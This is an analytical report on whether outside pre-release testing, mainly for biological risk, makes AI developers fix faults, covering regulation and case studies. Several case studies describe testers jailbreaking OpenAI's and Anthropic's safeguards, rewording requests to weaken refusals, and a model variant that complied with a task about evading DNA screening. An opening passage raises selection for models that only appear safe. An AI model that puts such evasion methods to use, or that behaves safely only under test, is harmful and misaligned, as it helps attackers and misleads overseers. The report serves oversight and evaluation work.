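Keeping the test questions private doesn't completely remove the problem. Even if nobody trains a model on the tests, developers will tend to keep the training methods whose models pass and drop the rest. Shevlane and colleagues worry that over many generations this could favour methods that produce models that only appear safe. They consider this pressure weaker than training on the tests directly, but it would be harder to notice because no one would have done anything dishonest.

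#### Rivals may release first

Delay costs more when a competitor is about to release a similar model. If two weeks' delay cost the developer $20 million instead of $5 million, the fix would cost $23 million in total, more than the $20 million expected loss even with publication. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor, which is consistent with this pressure.

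Regulators share this concern. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said there was clearly a danger that companies under competitive pressure would release products they had not tested enough. She thought the current risks were mainly in cybersecurity but named biological weapons as a more serious future risk.

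Testing can even intensify a race between developers. Results on dangerous abilities often correlate with a model's general ability, so competitors may learn from a published score that they are falling behind. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers warn each other promptly about models behaving in unintended ways. For dangerous capabilities, they suggest reporting only when a model passes a high threshold, and waiting until its release to share further details.

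The usual reply is that developers lose less by waiting if a rule makes all the leading ones wait. A compulsory waiting period would also make many fixes cheaper. If a developer can't release for a month anyway, a fix that takes two weeks adds no delay, and the total cost in the example falls from $8 million to $3 million. The rule would have less effect on competition from developers in other countries, which is one reason Lehane wants compatible international standards.

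Companies care a great deal about the length of the wait. A May 2026 draft of the White House order on early government access to models allowed the government up to 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed version allows up to 30. At the example's rate of $2.5 million a week, a 90-day wait would cost a developer about $32 million and a 14-day wait $5 million, if it could not use the time for anything else.

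#### Nobody may have to act on the result

A tester usually cannot make a developer change anything, and SecureBio says that developers have no general obligation to act on what outside evaluators find. Some proposals for compulsory testing would not change this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticises a plan for compulsory pre-release evaluation by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, because the centre could not block a release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed centre might have almost no effect on a company that wants to release quickly.

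Supporters can reply that formal powers are not the only source of consequences. SecureBio says that when officials became worried about Claude Fable 5's safeguards, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic withdrew it worldwide in response. The department later lifted its restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them.

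The episode shows that a government can seriously harm a developer at short notice, which gives developers a reason to make their safeguards convincing before release. But an improvised response gives them little incentive to fix any particular fault, because they can't easily prepare for a phone call about a concern that nobody had defined in advance. A published standard would give them something to check their models against. SecureBio thinks improvisation would be more dangerous in biology, where experts find it harder to agree on which capabilities are dangerous.

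### What the rules require

Laws can change each part of the developer's calculation. A duty to publish makes consequences more likely, a fine makes them more severe, and a minimum testing period can lower the extra cost of delay. The rules in force vary widely in how much they do each of these things.

The state entries in the table follow OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, a developer's outline of the laws rather than a legal analysis.

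| Rules | Must the developer test? | Must it publish? | Must it fix what it finds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (June 2026) | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Yes, for models with "systemic risk" | Article 55 has no duty to publish test results | Yes, it must mitigate systemic risks |
| California, SB 53 | It must assess the risks | Yes | OpenAI lists no general duty |
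| New York, RAISE Act | It must assess the risks | Yes | OpenAI lists no general duty |
| Illinois, SB 315 | It must assess the risks | Yes, with independent verification of key disclosures | OpenAI lists no general duty |
| United Kingdom | No | No | No |

#### The United States government

Federal rules used to be stronger. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*).

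Trump signed the current order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It requires agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

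The order does not mention biology, so a model that was unusually good at virology but ordinary at hacking would apparently not be covered. Federal testing for biological risk therefore depends mainly on CAISI's separate voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that CAISI had no permanent basis in law, so a later administration could change or end this work fairly easily.

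The administration finished the detailed framework for the order by the start of August but did not publish it. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose whether one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and called the process "productive".

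Secrecy weakens the incentive because customers and journalists can't react to a result they never see. A column in Semafor compared the framework unfavourably with drug approvals and car safety tests, neither of which is secret. But its author also defended some confidentiality, arguing that the framework's real use was to give the government early knowledge of what new models could do, which might be strategically valuable in cybersecurity. On that view, the framework is meant to prepare the government's defences, and any effect on the models would be incidental.

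#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these systems that clearly requires developers both to test their models and to reduce the risks they find. Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the main provision, which requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. Developers must also assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include serious harm to public health or security across the EU.

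The duty to mitigate lets developers choose the method, so a developer can comply without removing the harmful behaviour from the model itself.

An accompanying Code of Practice explains how to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code is voluntary, but developers who don't follow it must show that they meet the law in another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety chapter went far beyond existing industry practice.

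Developers who sign the code must also have independent outside evaluators test their models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki describes two exemptions. A developer can skip this step if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, a comparison based partly on benchmark scores. The second exemption avoids repeated work on minor updates, but it could also let a model with weakened safeguards skip outside testing, because two models with the same knowledge of biology may differ greatly in how often they refuse harmful requests.

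The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% would be $600 million. Even a 2% chance of that fine would add $12 million to the company's expected loss, more than the $8 million cost of the fix in the example.

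After OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies' systems, the European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned publicly on 11 September that the Commission could demand measures to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For most developers, a recall would be a much greater threat than a fine.

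The Commission's first formal step was milder. In August, its AI Office asked developers for information about subjects including safety, security and independent outside evaluations. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, if the answers are insufficient, the office can test a model itself and then require corrective measures.

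The EU system relies on regulators more than on public pressure. Authorities must keep the information they obtain under Article 55 confidential, so a developer may have to answer to regulators for a poor result without its customers learning of it. Confidentiality protects hazardous details and trade secrets, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the AI Office is enforcing the duty to mitigate.

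#### The American states

State laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. TensorFeed, a site that covers the AI industry, reports that its most demanding requirements apply to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and, before releasing a model, a report that includes a summary of their risk assessment.

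California requires the developer to publish a summary of its assessment before release, which makes a known fault more likely to have consequences. The developer writes the summary, however, and it can still be vague. Illinois goes further by requiring independent verification of key disclosures, which makes it riskier for a company to describe a weak test as thorough. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 takes much the same approach to disclosure as California's. All three states also require developers to report serious safety incidents.

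The laws have already changed what developers publish. OpenAI, for example, published a governance framework in response. But a company could produce such a document without changing a model.

California may also improve the supply of testers. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed two bills that the state's legislature had passed and sent to the governor. SB 813 would create a process to designate qualified independent assessors, and AB 1405 would set independence and accountability rules for AI auditors. As Lehane describes them, neither bill would by itself require a developer to fix a fault, but an auditor whose independence is protected has less reason to agree to an easy test.

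#### The United Kingdom

Britain relies on developers to cooperate with testing. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that UK AISI gets pre-release access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but the government has not committed to it.

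A voluntary system can still influence a developer that values the institute's expertise or goodwill. It may encourage openness, because a company might share an early version more readily with a partner than with a regulator that could fine it. But the company can withdraw its cooperation when a result would be most damaging.

#### Proposals in Congress

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law by early December 2026. Several proposals would require testing or give the government power over releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, so a weak final version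 could leave developers with fewer obligations than they have now.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would require large developers to test their models for serious risks and publish reports on new ones, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Registered outside evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

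This would connect a test result to a possible halt, which the state laws in OpenAI's outline do not do. However, the standard would be hard to meet with biological evidence. Testers can show that a model gives expert-level advice, but a judge would want to know how likely that advice is to lead to deaths in the near future. Written tests can't measure that likelihood, and uplift trials have so far given only rough estimates. A developer might therefore face little risk of a halt even after a worrying result.

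The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. The incident must occur outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A dangerous result in a pre-release biology test would not qualify, so the bill would do more to punish harm after release than to make developers fix faults found in testing.

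Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on how companies develop and release the most advanced models. The law firm expects the new Democratic majorities to push for legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain because a Republican president would have to sign it.

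## What did developers change after testers reported a problem?

Developers and testers have described several cases in which testing exposed a problem with a model or its safeguards. The same questions apply to each case:

- What did the testers find, and how long before release?
- Which layer of protection did the developer change?
- Did anyone test the change?
- Could ordinary users have met the fault?
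- Who describes what happened?

The last question matters because most of the accounts come from the developer, which chooses the findings it mentions.

### UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's safeguards

In May 2025 UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute tested prototypes for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute attacked them again. The two teams met roughly once a week until OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

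The institute's testers had far more access than a customer. They could use models with some protections removed, switch off individual safeguards, read OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and see the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so the testers could keep working after they triggered an alarm.

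UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI made different changes depending on the fault:

- It altered the product's set-up to close gaps through which harmful content could pass without triggering moderation.
- It corrected the way its systems enforced its policies.
- It gave its classifiers further training on particular weaknesses.
- It measured its monitoring against the universal jailbreaks the institute had found, and improved it.

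As OpenAI describes them, these were all changes to the systems around the models. Nothing in its account suggests that the models lost any knowledge of biology.

The institute kept testing while OpenAI made changes, so it tested at least some of the fixes. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the full system had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. OpenAI had switched off bans for the test, but those alarms would probably have led it to ban a real attacker.

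In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI says the time needed to get past biological safeguards rose from minutes to hours. The increase is consistent with this account but can't confirm it, because the institute does not name the systems it compared.

Ordinary users probably could not have found all of these faults. OpenAI says the institute's special access exposed some failures that would have been much harder for a malicious user to reach. The gaps in the product's set-up may have been easier to find, but OpenAI does not say which faults were present in a released product, or for how long.

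### Government tests of Anthropic's classifiers

On 12 September 2025, the day OpenAI published its account, Anthropic published a similar one, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. It describes how both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses before and after release, so the public product probably had some of them.

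Anthropic's responses ranged from a simple patch to a new design:

- It patched one group of weaknesses in its early classifiers.
- It improved its detection and filtering after testers found other ways to evade them.
- It restructured its safeguards after testers developed a sophisticated universal jailbreak.
- It was still working on its response to another universal jailbreak, which the testers had produced with an automated system.

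The restructuring is evidence against the objection that developers fix only what a test covers. Anthropic could have blocked only the one jailbreak the testers had found, but it says it changed the underlying design so that related attacks would fail too. However, it does not give attack success rates before and after the change, or say whether the testers confirmed that the new design resisted the whole class of attack. The testers could have checked this, because they continued to receive the latest versions.

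Close cooperation probably made the faults easier to fix. Anthropic showed the testers its classifiers' scores, so they could see how close each attempt came to being detected, and stayed in daily contact with them during critical phases. This allowed both sides to discuss particular attacks.

Anthropic's account is less precise than OpenAI's about how much the testers found. Anthropic does not say how many weaknesses they reported or when it fixed them, so readers can't work out how long the public product stayed vulnerable. The testers also challenged Anthropic's plans for monitoring and for responding quickly to new attacks, but Anthropic describes no specific change that followed.

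### Restored refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra

The clearest timeline of these cases comes from SecureBio, which tested GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. It reported that a variant with the biological classifiers turned off hardly ever refused a task about evading DNA screening. OpenAI supplied updated variants on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

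| Version tested on the DNA screening task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Earlier pre-release models, classifiers off | 100% |
| First GPT-6.2 Astra variant, classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated GPT-6.2 Astra variant, classifiers off | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra with production safeguards (three variants) | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra railfree variant | 0% |

OpenAI supplied the corrected variant a week after the preliminary findings and 11 days before release. SecureBio then reran the same task and confirmed that the model refused every request.

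The variants with production safeguards had refused throughout because OpenAI's system blocked the requests, so a member of the public using the product normally would not have got help with this task even if OpenAI had left the fault in place. The fault mattered for people the classifiers might not stop, such as an attacker who had got past them or an approved customer for whom OpenAI had turned them off. SecureBio considers trained refusals an important second layer of protection for this reason.

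In some cases the early variant replaced the hazardous part of a request with something harmless, then kept helping. This lowered the direct risk, but SecureBio warned that the same help could work in a harmful case. A tester who checked only whether the model had handled hazardous material could have missed this.

It is unclear how OpenAI restored the refusals. SecureBio says that the variants it assessed shared the same checkpoint and differed in their safeguards. If this includes the updated variant, OpenAI did not retrain the model between the two tests and may have changed the model's instructions or a setting. OpenAI had already trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company could make the model refuse more readily for users flagged as high-risk, and a similar control could explain such a quick change in GPT-6.2. Someone who stole the model's parameters could probably undo such a fix easily.

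The model also kept its ability to do the task, as shown by the railfree variant, which still did it fairly well. The retest used the task that had exposed the fault, so the 100% score is weaker evidence about other dangerous requests the early variant might have answered.

### Weak refusals in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio had reported problems with an OpenAI model's refusals earlier in the year, but no fix is documented. In its April 2026 test of GPT-5.5, with the biological content filter off, SecureBio found that experts could sometimes weaken a refusal by presenting the request differently, and that some refusals still contained part of the answer. SecureBio did not test systematically for jailbreaks, so it could not be sure how well the safeguards would withstand a highly motivated attacker.

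OpenAI summarised the assessment in its system card for GPT-5.5 but did not mention any change made in response. SecureBio's access ended on 9 April, and the card cites a source that OpenAI consulted on 23 April, so the company apparently had at least two weeks before publishing the card.

The two organisations also described the refusals differently. OpenAI wrote that the checkpoints had "stronger guardrails" than its previous leading model, while SecureBio reported that their behaviour was consistent with earlier models such as GPT-5.4. OpenAI's summary included SecureBio's uncertainty about jailbreaks and its concern that the model could help experts plan. It left out the findings that users could weaken refusals and that some refusals contained partial answers, so a reader who saw only the system card would have had little idea that there was anything to fix.

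OpenAI may have left the model's refusals unchanged because a classifier identified the most serious jailbreaks in the company's own tests. Expert attackers could make GPT-5.5 itself fail with sustained effort, but OpenAI reports that the final launch set-up blocked every high-severity biological jailbreak that these tests had identified and verified. The company therefore relied on the classifier to cover a weakness in the model. That may be enough for the public product, but it would not protect against an attacker who got past both the refusals and the classifier.

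GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused SecureBio's DNA screening task in only 23% of runs. According to SecureBio, the launch candidate of the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused a similar task outright, even with OpenAI's content filter off. OpenAI may have strengthened the refusals because of the earlier result, but SecureBio does not connect the two in its summary, and differences between the tasks may explain some of the change.

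OpenAI's models, by contrast, did not improve on BioTIER. GPT-5.5 refused 67.2% of the high-risk prompts in May 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% after its limited release on 26 June. SecureBio does not report any change by OpenAI in response to the second score.

A score of 66% may reflect a disagreement between OpenAI and SecureBio about what a public model should refuse, rather than faulty safeguards. Of BioTIER's 398 high-risk prompts, 249 concern the most dangerous topics and 149 concern dual-use research. A model with a policy of answering questions about dual-use research could refuse all of the first group and none of the second, and would then score 62.6%, slightly below OpenAI's results. A model that answered a third of the prompts in each group would score about 67%, but it would often help with the most dangerous topics. The overall score doesn't show which of these models GPT-5.6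 Sol more closely resembles.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 also reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for the model's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final ones because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. This test did not concern biology, but the same thing could happen in any test close to a release date.

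### What xAI published about Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results at launch. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission.

On 20 August, six weeks after the release, xAI published a model card. It gave scores on several biology tests and described filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. The criticism may have encouraged xAI to publish, although the company could have been planning to anyway.

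This case provides almost no evidence about whether testing changes a model. Without a report at launch, outsiders could not tell whether xAI had found a problem, fixed one, or released the model with a fault it knew about. Results published later can help users judge the product, but they don't show what influenced the decision to release it. The later card also gave other researchers figures to compare with their own.

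### Fewer biology blocks in Claude Fable 5

Developers also loosen safeguards after release. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives on ordinary questions about health and biology.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, explains why Anthropic had blocked so much at launch. The company said the model could outperform experts on some biology tasks, and it found in its own tests that the model could give someone trying to make a biological weapon significant help they could not find elsewhere. Anthropic also argued that attackers can disguise a dangerous request as research.

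Worrying test results led to stronger protection in the strict launch, even though Anthropic ran the tests itself. Anthropic left the ability in the model and controlled it with a classifier, and users had questions blocked and sessions interrupted as a result.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules its classifiers use to decide what to block. It kept its blocks on virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later described a biology access programme it had developed with the US government.

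Reducing false positives doesn't make a model less safe if the new classifier catches the same harmful requests as the old one. Anthropic gave no figure showing this, so without an outside retest, readers have to trust that it does.

The case also shows that developers get much more feedback about harmless questions that are blocked than about dangerous ones that are answered. A user who is wrongly blocked may complain the same day, but one who gets dangerous help has no reason to report it, so testers have to report those failures. If they test mainly before a release, customers may have more influence than testers over the safeguards in the months after it.

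### Did testing cause the fixes?

In the cases with a documented fix, the developer made a change after testers reported a fault. This does not prove that the testing caused the change, because the developer might have made it anyway.

#### Would the developer have found the fault anyway?

Developers find many faults themselves. In 2025, OpenAI's safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns, in addition to UK AISI's work. OpenAI also tests new models against attacks from earlier testing periods to see whether old weaknesses have returned. These tests would probably have found some of the faults that outsiders reported.

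GPT-6.2 Astra is an example of this uncertainty. In a passage quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says it adjusted the model's refusals for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) also reports that GPT-6.2 was easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. OpenAI does not mention SecureBio or its DNA screening task in that passage, and complying with a jailbreak is a different fault from complying with a direct request.

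The same adjustment could still have corrected both faults. SecureBio's report may have been the reason OpenAI corrected the refusals before release, unless OpenAI was already planning the adjustment, in which case the report may have changed little. The updated variant came a week after the report, which suggests a connection, but OpenAI would have been revising the model at that stage anyway.

The evidence that outside testers cause changes is stronger when a fault remains after the developer's own pre-release tests. The government testers found some of the weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers after release, so Anthropic had either missed these or failed to fix them in time. In a separate cybersecurity test, CAISI found two serious weaknesses while examining ChatGPT agent. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report, so the report very likely caused the fix. These examples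 show that outside testers can lead developers to make changes, but they are less useful for judging whether the testing has to happen before release.

A developer could estimate how many fixes depended on outside testers by comparing their reports with its own records. Suppose outside testers report 12 faults, and the developer's staff had already recorded four of them. At most eight of the resulting fixes depended on the outside testers. The number could be lower, because staff might have found some of the other eight faults themselves before release.

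The overlap can also give a rough estimate of how many faults remain. Suppose the developer's staff had found 20 faults in total. The outside testers found four of those 20, or one in five. If they were equally likely to find any fault, their 12 reports would represent about one-fifth of all the faults, which gives a total of 60:

total faults ≈ (20 × 12) / 4 = 60

Together, the two groups found 28 different faults (20 + 12 − 4), so about 32 would remain undiscovered. The real number could be higher, because both groups are likely to find the easiest faults and miss the hardest. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave figures of this kind in its account of the government tests.

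Developers also act on their own test results, even when this means limiting or withholding a model. Infobae reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-6.2's help with cybersecurity even though this blocked some legitimate research. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had earlier held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not stay within its authorised scope well enough. Neither decision was about biology, but both make it more plausible that OpenAI would have corrected some biological faults without outside pressure.

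#### Are failures to fix ever published?

Developers leave some reported faults unfixed. Anthropic disclosed that it was still responding to one universal jailbreak, and OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI had been unable to verify its final cybersecurity safeguards. SecureBio published GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal score without reporting an improvement. These isolated disclosures can't show how often this happens.

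Developers have a legitimate reason to say little about faults they have not fixed, since an attacker could exploit them. This caution also makes successful fixes easier to publish than failed ones.

Selective disclosure could make the public record show a much higher fix rate than the true one. Suppose testers report 100 faults and the developer fixes 50, but it describes all 50 fixes and only five of the unfixed faults. Readers would see 55 cases, 91% of them fixed, when the true rate was 50%.

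Developers could correct much of this distortion by publishing how many faults each tester reported, how many were fixed, how many the tester rechecked and how many were still open after 90 days. An attacker would learn little from these numbers. OpenAI has made a start by disclosing that UK AISI sent it "more than a dozen" reports, but it does not say how many led to a fix that the institute confirmed.

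Independent publication also helps. SecureBio published its summary of GPT-6.2 Astra on 2 December, 15 days after release. OpenAI had made the fix almost a month earlier, so public criticism could not have caused it, but OpenAI probably expected SecureBio to publish what it found. The report would have shown outsiders if OpenAI had left the fault in place.

#### Do cooperative developers select themselves?

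OpenAI and Anthropic chose to give these testers access. Companies that do this may care more about safety, have more staff to fix faults, or expect to gain more from a good reputation. They might therefore fix more faults than other companies even without outside testing.

OpenAI described several safeguard fixes in 2025, while xAI released Grok 4 without publishing its test results. Outside testing could explain this difference, but the companies could also have differed before any tester became involved, which makes it difficult to learn much from comparing them.

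Comparing two models from the same developer avoids some of this problem. OpenAI cooperated with SecureBio on both GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but only the second test led to a documented fix of the reported fault, possibly because its result was easier to act on. SecureBio could show that the refusal rate on one task had fallen from 100% to 2.1%, and both sides could check when it had returned to 100%. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio had examples of refusals that varied with the wording of a request, but had not measured how often an attacker could exploit this.

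That explanation is tentative because it is based on two cases, and OpenAI may have made changes to GPT-5.5 that it did not report. If it is right, testers could get more faults fixed by giving developers repeatable measurements as well as expert judgements.

An experiment could separate the effect of testers' reports from fixes the developer would have made anyway. Testers could randomly split low-risk findings into two groups, report one group immediately and hold the other for two weeks. If the developer fixed many more faults from the first group during that time, the reports would be the likely cause. Testers could not responsibly delay reporting a serious biological weakness, so the experiment would not show how developers respond to the most dangerous faults.

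### The cases side by side

The table covers the cases involving biological safeguards. "No change reported" means that the sources in the last column do not describe a change, but the developer may still have made one privately.

| Case | What testing or use revealed | Timing | What changed | Did the tester check the change? | Could ordinary users have met the fault? | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
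| OpenAI's safeguards, 2025 | More than a dozen weaknesses | During the two to three months before release | Product set-up, policy enforcement and classifiers | Yes, through repeated rounds of testing | Possibly some; others needed special access | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Several weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks | Before and after release | Classifiers and the design of the safeguards; one response unfinished | Testers received later versions, but Anthropic gives no results | Probably, for faults found after release | Anthropic |
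| GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | Only 2.1% of requests refused on one task with classifiers off | Reported 18 days before release | The model's refusals, possibly through a setting | Yes, the updated variant refused 100% | No, production safeguards blocked the requests | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Refusals that users could weaken, and some partial answers | Test ended at least two weeks before the system card | No change reported | No retest of a fix reported | Unclear, because the content filter was off | SecureBio and OpenAI |
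| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | 66% of high-risk prompts refused | After limited release | No change reported | No retest of a fix reported | Users in the limited release could have | SecureBio |
| Grok 4, 2025 | No results published at launch | Model card six weeks after release | Publication of results and a description of filters | Unknown | Unknown | xAI |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Too many harmless biology queries blocked | Change about two months after release | Classifier rules, which Anthropic loosened | Anthropic reports only its own tests | Yes, many did | Anthropic and Constantin |
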